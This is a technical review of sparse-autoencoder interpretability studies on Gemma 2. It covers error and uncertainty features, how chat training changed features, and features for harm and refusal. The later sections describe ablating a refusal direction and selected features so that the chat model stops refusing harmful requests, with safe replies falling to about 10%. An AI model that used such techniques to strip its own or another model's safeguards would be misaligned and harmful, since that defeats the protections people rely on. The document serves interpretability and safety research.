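A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about it wrong, so several groups have looked for features that predict errors. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole question but before it starts to answer. A feature found there could reflect doubt between several answers, an answer that will be wrong, or a question that the provided text doesn't answer. These often occur together, but a model can also be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a correct one.

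### The "unknown" feature

Ferrando and colleagues put their questions about films, cities and songs to chat models and kept only those the model tried to answer. They read the features at the last word of the marker that opens the model's turn. When they looked for entity features, they had counted how often each feature fired. A feature for uncertainty might fire on every question, only more strongly before an error, so here they ranked features by a t-statistic (written so that a high value points to errors):

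t = (mean before wrong answers − mean before correct answers) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The means are the feature's average strength before wrong and correct answers, s₁ and s₂ are the corresponding standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. Suppose a feature always fires, with an average strength of 3 before wrong answers and 2 before correct ones. Its separation score is zero, but with 200 answers of each kind and a standard deviation of 2 for both, its t-statistic is 1 ÷ √(0.02 + 0.02) = 5. As before, the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the entity types.

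The top feature activates on web text about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a patient whose condition the police have not disclosed. It separated wrong from correct answers on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.732 and an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that get flagged), and even a useless detector can score well on it. If half of all answers are wrong, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67.

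Ferrando and colleagues found this feature in Gemma 2B IT, the 2B chat model of the first Gemma generation, not in Gemma 2. They used a dictionary for layer 13 that was released separately from Gemma Scope. Gemma 2B IT has 18 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, but their similar names make it easy to credit the result to the wrong model.

The paper also runs the same search on the Gemma 2 9B chat model, at the three layers that have dictionaries for that model. It plots the strengths of the two best features and describes a similar separation between correct and wrong answers, but gives no AUROC or F1. It reports no linear probe for comparison and no steering test for either model. The older model's score covers all errors together. Wrong answers should be more common for unfamiliar names, so the feature may partly detect the same thing as the entity features.

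### Predicting wrong code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used the same approach on Gemma 2 2B. The base model wrote programs to solve Python problems from a benchmark of 1,000, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three of its tests. They picked two features based on their activation at the last token of the prompt, one that was stronger before wrong programs and another that was stronger before correct ones.

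The feature for wrong programs had an F1 of 0.821 and the one for correct programs 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness. The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation. The base model solved only 29.9% of the problems and the chat model 38.4%, so a detector that flags every program as wrong already gets a high F1:

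| What the feature detects | F1 of the feature | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs, base model | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| Correct programs, base model | 0.504 | 0.46 |
| Wrong programs, chat model | 0.772 | 0.76 |

The feature for wrong programs flagged 98.5% of them, but 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong, which is nearly the same as the share of wrong programs overall. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, which is slightly better than chance but too weak to warn of errors reliably.

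Steering with a third feature, chosen because it fired more often before correct programs, did not help either. It fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the base model's pass rate, that would fix about 28 programs and break about 44 in every thousand.

### Questions that have no answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether one feature works across different kinds of question. They studied answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer. They call their main model the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 without giving its size, but it must be the 9B because that is the only chat model with its own Gemma Scope dictionaries. They used the 131k-feature dictionaries for layers 20 and 31.

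They took 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, half of them unanswerable from the passage. For each feature they fitted a slope and a cutoff to its value at the last token of the prompt, then selected the features that best predicted answerability. In most of the analysis they used the value before the JumpReLU threshold, which also gives a reading for features that do not fire. The linear probe had the same training questions but could use the whole residual stream. They then tested both, without retraining, on other datasets:

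| Dataset | Test questions | What makes a question unanswerable | Results at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage lacks the answer | Best features about 80% accurate, probe about 90% |
| IDK | 484 | A short passage omits the detail asked for | A few features match the probe |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with the passage of a similar question | Features do badly |
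| Equations | 2,000 | A variable has no given value | Several features and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | 600 | The person named is invented | A few features do fairly well, probe does badly |

The probe performs better on SQuAD, as expected given its many more trained weights, but neither method is reliable on other datasets. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference to either method, so the failures come from the kind of question, not the template.

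When Heindrich and colleagues searched the dictionary separately for each dataset, they found a feature with more than 80% accuracy for every one. Luck cannot explain this, because on 600 questions the best of 131,072 random features would typically reach only about 60%. But at layer 20, the features that worked for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those found by searching on SQuAD. Each may also depend on something particular to its dataset. For example, an unanswerable equation contains a letter that does not appear earlier in the prompt, and a feature for new symbols would detect that without representing answerability.

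Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other datasets. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD generally made transfer worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions were all created by the same mismatching procedure. Results were weaker in the 2B and base models, where the best features reached only about 70%.

The celebrity questions are the closest to a test of entity recognition, since they contrast popular actors with random combinations of common names. At layer 20, almost all the features chosen on SQuAD did very badly on these questions, and so did the probe. The 9B chat model does not seem to use the same feature to represent a fact missing from a passage and an unfamiliar name, although both make a question unanswerable.

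### Being unsure and being wrong

Multiple-choice questions make it possible to separate doubt from error, because the probabilities of the answer letters give a direct measure of confidence. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, did this for the 9B base model with the 16k dictionaries for all 42 layers. They used MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and measured uncertainty as entropy:

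H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

H is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. The researchers called the quarter of questions with the lowest H confident and the quarter with the highest H uncertain, and left out the rest. To find uncertainty features, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct answers. To find error features, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct answers. They then tested what the features do by setting them to zero at the last token of the prompt.

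| Type of feature | Number found | Effect of setting features to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 7,766 | The worst single feature lowers accuracy by 8.7 points |
| Error only | 3,778 | Accuracy changes by −0.01 points on average |
| Both | 934 | 39 selected features together raise accuracy by 0.2 points and cut entropy from 0.529 to 0.278 |

The counts are not reliable. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests, so up to 5% of features with no real difference could have passed. The classification of error features also looks especially unstable. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 16.4% of the error features stayed in their category, and most of the rest moved into the mixed group. By comparison, 61.1% of the uncertainty features and 63.1% of the mixed features stayed in theirs.

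The experiment with the mixed features is more informative because the researchers selected the 39 features on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. Removing a matched set of random features left entropy at 0.528. Patel and colleagues describe the mixed features as harmful to the model's output, but removing them raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct answers out of 7,021. Their removal mainly made the model more confident in answers that were right about as often as before. The features therefore look more like part of how the model sets its confidence than a source of errors.

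The same 39 features also lowered entropy on two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and RACE, without being reselected. This is the best evidence so far that Gemma 2 has a confidence signal that carries over to new questions, though all three tests have the same format. The result also partly follows from the method. The model computes its answer probabilities from the residual stream at the token where the researchers read the features, so late-layer features should track entropy closely.

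The abstract's larger figures, a 1.1-point gain in accuracy and a 75% drop in entropy, come from Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that predicts correct answers from three mixed features, with an AUROC of 0.787, also comes from that model. Even on Llama, output entropy was a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.805.

### Detectors built from many features

A detector can combine many features if no single one is enough. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built one from 100 Gemma Scope features for the 9B model, using the 131k base-model dictionaries. To choose layers, they averaged the feature strengths for factual answers at each layer and measured each sample's squared distance from that average, which they call the sample's energy. The gap in energy between hallucinated and factual samples grew about twentyfold from layer 23 to layer 35, which they interpret as a phase transition.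 But activations in Gemma 2 generally grow with depth, and the measure doesn't correct for this, so part of the increase may be a change of scale.

Within those layers, they scored each feature by how directly it favours the wrong answer:

C = s · d·(u_wrong − u_correct)

Here s is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and each u is the vector the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for that word. If each unit of strength raises the wrong word's score by 0.3 and lowers the correct word's by 0.1, a strength of 5 gives C = 2. The formula leaves out what later layers do with the feature. Chen and colleagues call the selected features "mechanistically responsible" for hallucinations, but they used them for detection and did not ablate them to see whether the errors disappear.

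A logistic regression on the top 100 features then classified the samples. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,440 samples from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and tested it on 360 more and on 4,000 from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. These are the AUROCs beside those of their eight baselines:

| Detector | What it uses | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Entropy | Output probabilities | 0.549 | 0.709 |
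| Semantic Entropy | Disagreement in meaning between answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| Lexical Similarity | Shared wording between answers | 0.643 | 0.654 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Consistency between answers | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | Internal activations | 0.605 | 0.615 |
| MHAD | Internal activations | 0.642 | 0.610 |
| SAPLMA | Trained classifier on activations | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | Trained classifier on activations | 0.844 | 0.789 |
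| HalluSAE | 100 Gemma Scope features | 0.929 | 0.804 |

The detector leads HaloScope by 0.085 on HaluEval but only 0.015 on TriviaQA, so most of its advantage disappears on new data. Random features from the same layers scored 0.76 and 0.68, which shows that selecting features helps. The main comparison gives an accuracy of 82.8% on HaluEval, but a later one gives 85.6% for what appears to be the same detector.

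Some features are very narrow. Chen and colleagues describe one associated with wrong answers that give the year 1993, and another with mixing up pairs such as Tesla and Edison. A detector that adds up many such features can work well even if the model has no general representation of being wrong.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, adapted the method to multiple-choice questions and tested it on the 1B and 4B chat models of the later Gemma 3. The detector's average AUROC was 0.775, against 0.761 for random features. They also checked whether each feature depended on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers or surface properties of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of the four, and 95.5% of the 711 features that the detector used failed. The check is strict, since about 59% would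 fail by chance if the four were independent. Even so, the result suggests that much of what such a detector learns comes from the format of the questions.

Editing the detector's features one at a time at the last token of the prompt changed the gap between the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for random features, but it did not correct detectably more answers. The comparison is uneven because the random features fire far less often. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Gemma 2 9B, where removing the mixed features changed confidence much more than accuracy.

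### One signal or several

The evidence suggests that Gemma 2 has several narrow signals rather than a general one. In the 9B chat model, different features detect different kinds of unanswerable question. In the 9B base model, features that track confidence carry over between multiple-choice tests, but nobody has shown that they predict wrong code, forgotten facts or missing information in a passage. Judging by the text it fires on, the "unknown" feature looks most like a general signal, but it comes from an older model and was tested only on questions about films, cities and songs.

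A general signal could exist even if no single feature represents it, because a dictionary can divide one direction among many features. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, no single feature explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses a linear probe to argue that one direction signals contextual hallucinations. But the probed model reads text that another model wrote, such as news summaries from GPT-4.1 mini, so the probe does not measure doubt about the model's own answers. In Gemma 2, the probes trained on SQuAD did not transfer reliably either, so the dictionaries alone do not explain the failure to find a general signal. A stronger test would train a probe on several kinds of error and measure it on a kind left out of its training.

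## What chat training changed in Gemma 2's features

Most claims about Gemma 2's chat models rely on a dictionary trained on a base model. Such a dictionary can mislead because chat training may have changed when an old feature fires, so that its label no longer fits. Chat training may also have added a direction that the dictionary has no feature for, so a search would find nothing even though the chat model uses the concept. The same problem applies to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for the Qwen models, which uses the base version of six of its seven models.

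### Using a base dictionary on a chat model

Tests on other models in July 2024 suggested that dictionaries trained on a base model usually work on its chat version too. When a base dictionary's reconstructions replaced one middle layer's activations in the Mistral 7B chat model, the model predicted text almost as well as with a dictionary trained on the chat model. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave a similar result, but the first-generation Gemma 2B did not, probably because chat training had changed its weights more than usual. The tests excluded extremely large activations (under 1% of the total), which occurred mostly at the first token of a text, because the dictionaries reconstructed them badly.

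Lieberum and colleagues ran the comparison on the Gemma 2 9B chat model, using 1,024 of its replies. The base dictionaries harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did. The gap was larger on a second measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = squared reconstruction error ÷ squared error from always guessing the average activation

To explain the difference, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly existing features fire, but also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing these new features would raise the FVU without much harming predictions.

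This comparison is more lenient toward the base dictionaries than it appears. Lieberum and colleagues did not train the chat dictionaries on real conversations either, so they may also lack features that appear only in such conversations. Averaging over whole replies can also hide a failure at the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

Prediction quality is even less informative for the user's prompt, where most studies of refusal and entity recognition read their features. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base dictionary there sometimes improved the chat model's predictions. They attribute this to chat training, which rewards good replies but not accurate predictions of the user's words. For the 2B chat model, they report only the FVU on prompts, which they consider good, and no 2B chat dictionary exists for comparison.

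Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the chat model from that of chat text. Instead of using Gemma Scope, they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 features for six base models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at an early, a middle and a late layer. Switching from web text to conversations while keeping the base model raised the FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3%. These are overall figures for the six models, and the Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any increase. Most of the increase therefore comes from the kind of text, which suggests that training a base dictionary partly on conversations would be an easy improvement.

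Galichin and colleagues also used conversations to train dictionaries on the chat models. The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than these, despite being trained on four times as much text.

How well a base model's dictionaries transfer to its chat version may also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked words. In the chat version, base and chat dictionaries worked almost equally well except at the deepest layer tested.

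### Old features firing in new places

A dictionary could transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. They ran the base and chat models on identical web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13 to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios:

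explained ratio = squared error of the dictionary on the chat activation ÷ squared distance between the chat and base activations

intersection ratio = features active in both models ÷ features active in either

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary allows 100 active features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this change "feature drift", in which the features stay the same but chat training changes when and how strongly they fire.

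These ratios are also consistent with chat training having added new features. At an explained ratio of 0.5, the dictionary's error is half as large as the difference between the models, and this error could include the directions that chat training added. The low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how many features two equally dissimilar activations from the same model would share.

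An experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B provides more direct evidence. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction at layer 15 of the chat model, then looked for base-dictionary features that fire more strongly on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They selected one set of 64 features using the chat model's activations and a second set of 64 using the base model's. From each set, they built the combination closest to the refusal direction and used it to intervene on the chat model.

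| Result with 64 features | Selected in the chat model | Selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation (100% before) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after steering | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five features appeared in both selections. The chat selection removed refusals about as well as the true refusal direction did, so directions already in the base dictionary are enough to control much of this behaviour. This is good evidence that the chat model reuses base features, but two details weaken the comparison. The chat selection was closer to the refusal direction, so it should have had a larger effect regardless of where the features came from. Galichin and colleagues also read the chat model at the end of its turn markers but the base model at a plain line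 break, so some of the difference between the selections may come from prompt format.

A cosine similarity of 0.51 also means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest could be spread over many other base features, or chat training could have introduced it.

### One dictionary for two models

To look for new features directly, researchers can train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token and produces a single list of feature strengths, from which it rebuilds each activation separately:

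f = ReLU(W_base x_base + W_chat x_chat + b)

x̂_base = D_base f + c_base

x̂_chat = D_chat f + c_chat

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, and unlike in an ordinary SAE, their lengths can vary. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero because it does not help to rebuild the base activation. The relative length of the two directions can then be used to sort the features:

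r = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) ÷ the larger of the two)

A feature whose base and chat directions have equal lengths has r = 0.5, and one with no base direction has r = 1. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that the features of a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fall into three clear groups by r: shared, base-only and chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many features are wrongly classified as chat-only. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on layer 13 of the 2B base and chat models, using equal amounts of web text and conversations. With the standard training method, 3,176 features counted as chat-only (r of at least 0.9), but most of them were also present in the base model in some form.

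The cause is the standard sparsity penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

strength × (base length + chat length)

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which it creates false chat-only features. In what they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base direction altogether. Suppose a feature with strength 1 stands for a concept whose true length m is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. In a simplified version of the loss, training chooses a length ℓ for each model that minimises

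½(m − ℓ)² + 0.4ℓ

The best length is m − 0.4, or zero if m is below 0.4. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets a length of zero, even though the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength.

In Latent Decoupling ("latent" is Minder and colleagues' word for a feature), the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a matching base-only feature. If the concept has strength 3 and both directions have length 1, a single shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the training penalty. Two separate features add 3 × 1 + 3 × 1, which is also 6, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs, in which the chat-only and base-only directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

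### Testing and correcting the chat-only label

Their test, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in each model. It finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits a target y over many tokens:

β = the value that minimises the sum of ‖β f d_chat − y‖²

In the test for Complete Shrinkage, y is what remains of the activation after subtracting every other feature's contribution. Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's gives about 0 for a chat-only feature and about 1 for a shared one. In the example above, the ratio is 0.3. In the test for Latent Decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction, which will contain the concept in the base model if a twin feature supplies it. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 in the first test and below 0.5 in the second.

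A second crosscoder used a method called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, 100 per token on average. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a weak but useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two features now takes two of the 100 places instead of one, so the method favours a single shared feature.

| Type of feature | Standard training | BatchTopK |
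|---|---|---|
| Shared (r from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only (r up to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only (r from 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 passed Latent Scaling, but chat training added more features than these. When Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest r, more of them passed than of the 3,176 from standard training, at every cutoff they tried. Many chat-specific features therefore fall just below the 0.9 line. BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. It picks a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Removing this bias produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed the test did not increase.

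To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activation at layer 13, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. Across 512 conversations, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens.

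Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest r, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. So r identifies features that matter for chat behaviour, at least with this training method. With standard training, the bottom half did better than the top half. The top half from BatchTopK contained 1,588 features, so its result does not show how much the 134 chat-only features contribute by themselves.

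The crosscoder also misses a lot, including some of what chat training changed. Over full replies, the part of the chat activation that it failed to reconstruct brought the base model slightly closer to the chat model than the part it did reconstruct.

### What the chat-only features respond to

Several of the chat-only features concern reasons to decline a request. Minder and colleagues tried four of them on the same prompts:

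| Feature | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | A stated dislike of French people | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149, harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24613, harmful content | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384, stereotypes | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 7736, sensitive topics | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

(The descriptions follow the example prompts. The paper's summary table appears to swap those of 24613 and 20384.)

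Steering the 2B chat model with two of these features produced different kinds of refusal when the prompt asked how to make cheese. Feature 70149 produced a statement that the model could not provide instructions, and feature 20384 produced a warning against stereotypes. Both responses then discussed cheese-making. The test used one prompt, and feature 20384 needed five times its highest natural strength, so the result shows more about what the features can do than about what they normally do.

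Feature 6583 responds to questions that need information the model has no access to. It activates at 52.4 on a question about the current gold price and at 0 on one about what determines the price. Standard training produced a feature with a similar description, which also passed Latent Scaling, so feature 6583 does not depend on a single training run. It may contribute to knowledge refusals, but Minder and colleagues did not steer with it or compare it with the entity features. Feature 58070 fires when a request leaves out necessary details, and feature 14350 fires when the user states something false. Other features respond to requests for summaries or replies of a particular length. The researchers based these descriptions on reading examples and then writing their own test prompts, so the descriptions have no error rates.

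Of the chat-only features, 40% have most of their activity on the turn markers around messages, and 67% have at least a third of it there. Using the chat model's activations at the markers alone brought the base model about as close to chat behaviour as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features. Gemma Scope's base dictionaries were trained on plain documents without these markers, so they are probably least reliable at the markers, where much of the chat model's behaviour is determined.

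### Reused or new

A chat-only feature need not be a new direction, so the crosscoder results do not necessarily conflict with feature drift. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires on different text. A crosscoder feature has one activation strength for both models, so if the chat model uses an old direction where the base model does not, the crosscoder needs a separate chat-only feature for those cases. About 60% of the 109 twin pairs mostly fired in different contexts, which is what drift would produce.

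An ordinary dictionary can also reveal chat-specific features. In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained one on the chat model and used Latent Scaling to pick out the features specific to that model. They report that this worked well but has trouble detecting old features that the chat model uses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder learns separate chat-specific features for these uses. They also trained a dictionary directly on the difference between the two models' activations, to focus it on what chat training changed.

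Chat training seems to have changed Gemma 2 2B mostly by reusing features the base model already had. The base and chat models share the large majority of crosscoder features, and base features can control refusal once researchers select them by their activity in the chat model. The claim that chat training adds nothing new has much weaker support, since base dictionaries reconstruct chat activations less well than chat dictionaries do and capture only part of the refusal direction. Researchers could settle individual cases by taking the direction of a chat-only feature, such as 6583, and searching for text on which the base model uses it for a related purpose.

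In studies that use Gemma Scope, finding a base feature that works in the chat model is therefore more informative than failing to find one. Directions missing from the base dictionary may also partly explain why the unknown-entity feature accounted for less of the chat model's refusals than a direction computed from the chat model's own activations.

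## Features for harmful content and for refusal

A chat model may refuse a request because the request involves a dangerous subject, a crime or a risk to the user. The refusal direction combines all such reasons into one number. Sparse dictionaries might separate these reasons into different features, and researchers have tried this on Gemma 2's 2B and 9B chat models.

### One direction for many refusals

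Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the idea of a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the first-generation Gemma 2B and 7B models but not Gemma 2. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

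The refusal direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could instead represent "harm" or "danger". When they added it to the first-generation Gemma 7B, for example, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is weak evidence about what the direction represents, because a model pushed into refusing may generate a made-up reason.

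The ambiguity comes from how the direction is calculated. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in their content and in how the model is about to respond, so the difference between the averages includes both. Suppose harm and refusal have separate, perpendicular directions h and r of length 1, and the difference between the averages is

d = 3h + 4r

Suppose a direction d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a harm direction h and 0.8 with a refusal direction r. A reading of 3 along d could come from harm alone at strength 5 or from refusal alone at strength 3.75. A dictionary with separate features for h and r could distinguish the two cases.

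### Concepts that push towards refusal

In a two-week project, researchers traced the refusal direction in the 2B chat model back to features at layer 5. They used a base-model dictionary from Gemma Scope. First they measured R, the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last token before the reply. They then calculated how R would respond to a small change in the earlier activations (its gradient, written ∇R) and scored each feature by

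score = d · ∇R

where d is now the feature's direction. A score of 0.5 at a token means that adding one unit of the feature there would raise R by about 0.5. The researchers added up the scores over all the tokens in the prompt.

They tried this on three requests that they had written to be close to the border between answering and refusing:

| Subject of the request | Features that push towards refusal |
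|---|---|
| Hugging someone | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory experiment with a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Receiving a payment from a client | Scams, hiding, fakes |

The model answered all three requests until the researchers added one of these features to the prompt's tokens. It then refused, usually giving a reason that matched the feature. With the infectious-disease feature, for instance, its refusal said that the experiment could create a dangerous pathogen. The top features for the hugging request also raised R more than random features did. Features for greetings, farewells and friendly gestures were at the other end of the ranking and push the model towards answering.

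The score does not account for whether a feature is active. An inactive feature with a score of 2 ranks above an active one with a score of 0.5 and a strength of 6, although the first contributes nothing to R and the second contributes about 3. The "sexual content" feature may therefore have been inactive on the original hugging request. The experiment shows which concepts would make the model refuse if they were present, but it does not explain a refusal that the model made on its own.

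The matching reasons are also less informative than they seem, because adding an infectious-disease feature makes the model read the prompt as involving that subject, and almost any reply might then mention it. But the effect appeared at about the strength the features naturally reach, which makes it more credible than many steering results. The researchers described the three requests as very cherry-picked and expected the method to produce less interpretable features on less borderline requests.

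### Shared and category-specific features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied requests that the 2B chat model does refuse. They also used base-model dictionaries, which they describe as about 32 times as wide as the residual stream. The closest Gemma Scope width is 65k. Their requests came from the seven of the dataset's 11 categories that the model refused more than 80% of the time: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and adult content.

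For each of seven categories, Yeo and colleagues kept the features closest to the refusal direction at every layer. They then chose the 20 with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply opens like a typical refusal. Seven features appeared in all seven lists. They call these refusal features and the rest harm features.

Yeo and colleagues based the names on an intervention. Changing the shared features affected refusals more than changing the category-specific ones, even within the category the specific features came from. This is some evidence that the shared features are closer to the decision to refuse. The researchers describe several of the shared features as relating to caution or a need for approval, which fits this interpretation.

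However, a feature for harm in general would also appear in all seven lists. Selecting features by how many categories they cover separates general features from specific ones, but calling the general ones "refusal" requires further evidence. Some of the remaining features, including those for violence, legal terms and consequences, also occur in several categories. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model may go from harm to legality, then to consequences, then to refusal, but they did not test this longer sequence.

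*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), a study of Llama and Qwen models, separates the two concepts without a dictionary. It takes a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In another task, however, adding one has the opposite effect to adding the other, so they cannot be two versions of the same signal. This tests the distinction more directly than counting how many categories share a feature.

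### From harm to refusal

To test whether harm features drive the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features:

suppression = (normal strength − strength after the change) ÷ normal strength

In the 2B chat model, suppression averaged 0.48 across the seven categories, meaning that the combined strength of the refusal features fell by an average of 48%. For a much larger set of random features, the average was 0.05. The probability of the usual first word of a refusal fell by 0.71, compared with 0.06 for the random features.

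The positions where the features activate support the same order. Harm features often respond to the words that express the harmful content, while refusal features are strongest on the turn markers at the end of the prompt. Attention can't use later tokens, so those words can influence the turn markers but not the reverse. This and the drop in the refusal features make it plausible that harmful content leads to refusal through these features.

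The preselection makes the result harder to interpret because every candidate was already similar to the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.23 for the refusal features and 0.19 for the harm features, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Changing a harm feature therefore also changes the activation slightly along the refusal direction, which may directly change the value of a refusal feature.

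The overlap between one harm feature and one refusal feature should be small. If the refusal direction is all they have in common, their similarity is about 0.19 × 0.23 ≈ 0.044. But each category has 13 harm features. If all 13 fell by 10 on the same token, a refusal feature that reads along its own direction would register a drop of

13 × 10 × 0.044 ≈ 5.7

before the model had done any further computation. This can happen only where both kinds of feature are active on the same token. It can't explain an effect that starts at the harmful words and reaches the turn markers through attention, but Yeo and colleagues did not report the two effects separately.

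Yeo and colleagues did not match the random features to the harm features by similarity to the refusal direction, so the random features do not control for that similarity. The control is also weaker than its size suggests. The random set was 100 times larger, at about 1,300 features, but the intervention rescales a feature's existing activation, so it does not change inactive features. If about 100 of the 65,536 features are active on a token, only about two of the 1,300 would be active there. A fairer control would use features that are unrelated to harm but as active on these prompts and as close to the refusal direction as the harm features.

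Yeo and colleagues also chose features on some of the same data they used to evaluate them. For their main comparison of selection methods, they explained that they wanted to find causes of refusal in those prompts and were not testing generalisation. The effect may therefore be smaller on new requests. More than 60% of the shared features reappeared when the researchers repeated the search on another collection of harmful requests, which gives these features some support beyond the original data. Two random lists of 20 drawn from the roughly 260 candidates would share only about 8% of their features.

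Harm features may also affect refusal without acting through the seven shared features. Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features while holding the shared features at their original values. If harm acted only through the shared features, this should have prevented any effect on refusal. It nearly did in Llama 3.1 8B, but the harm features in Gemma 2 still had some influence. They also found large changes in Gemma's harm features at the final turn markers, and suggest that these features may affect refusal directly.

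The evidence therefore supports a causal link from harm features to refusal in the 2B chat model, but the strict two-step chain remains uncertain. An experiment could test the chain by changing only the harm features at the harmful words and measuring the effect on refusals twice, once with the shared features free to change and once with them held fixed. The difference would show how much of the effect passes through the shared features.

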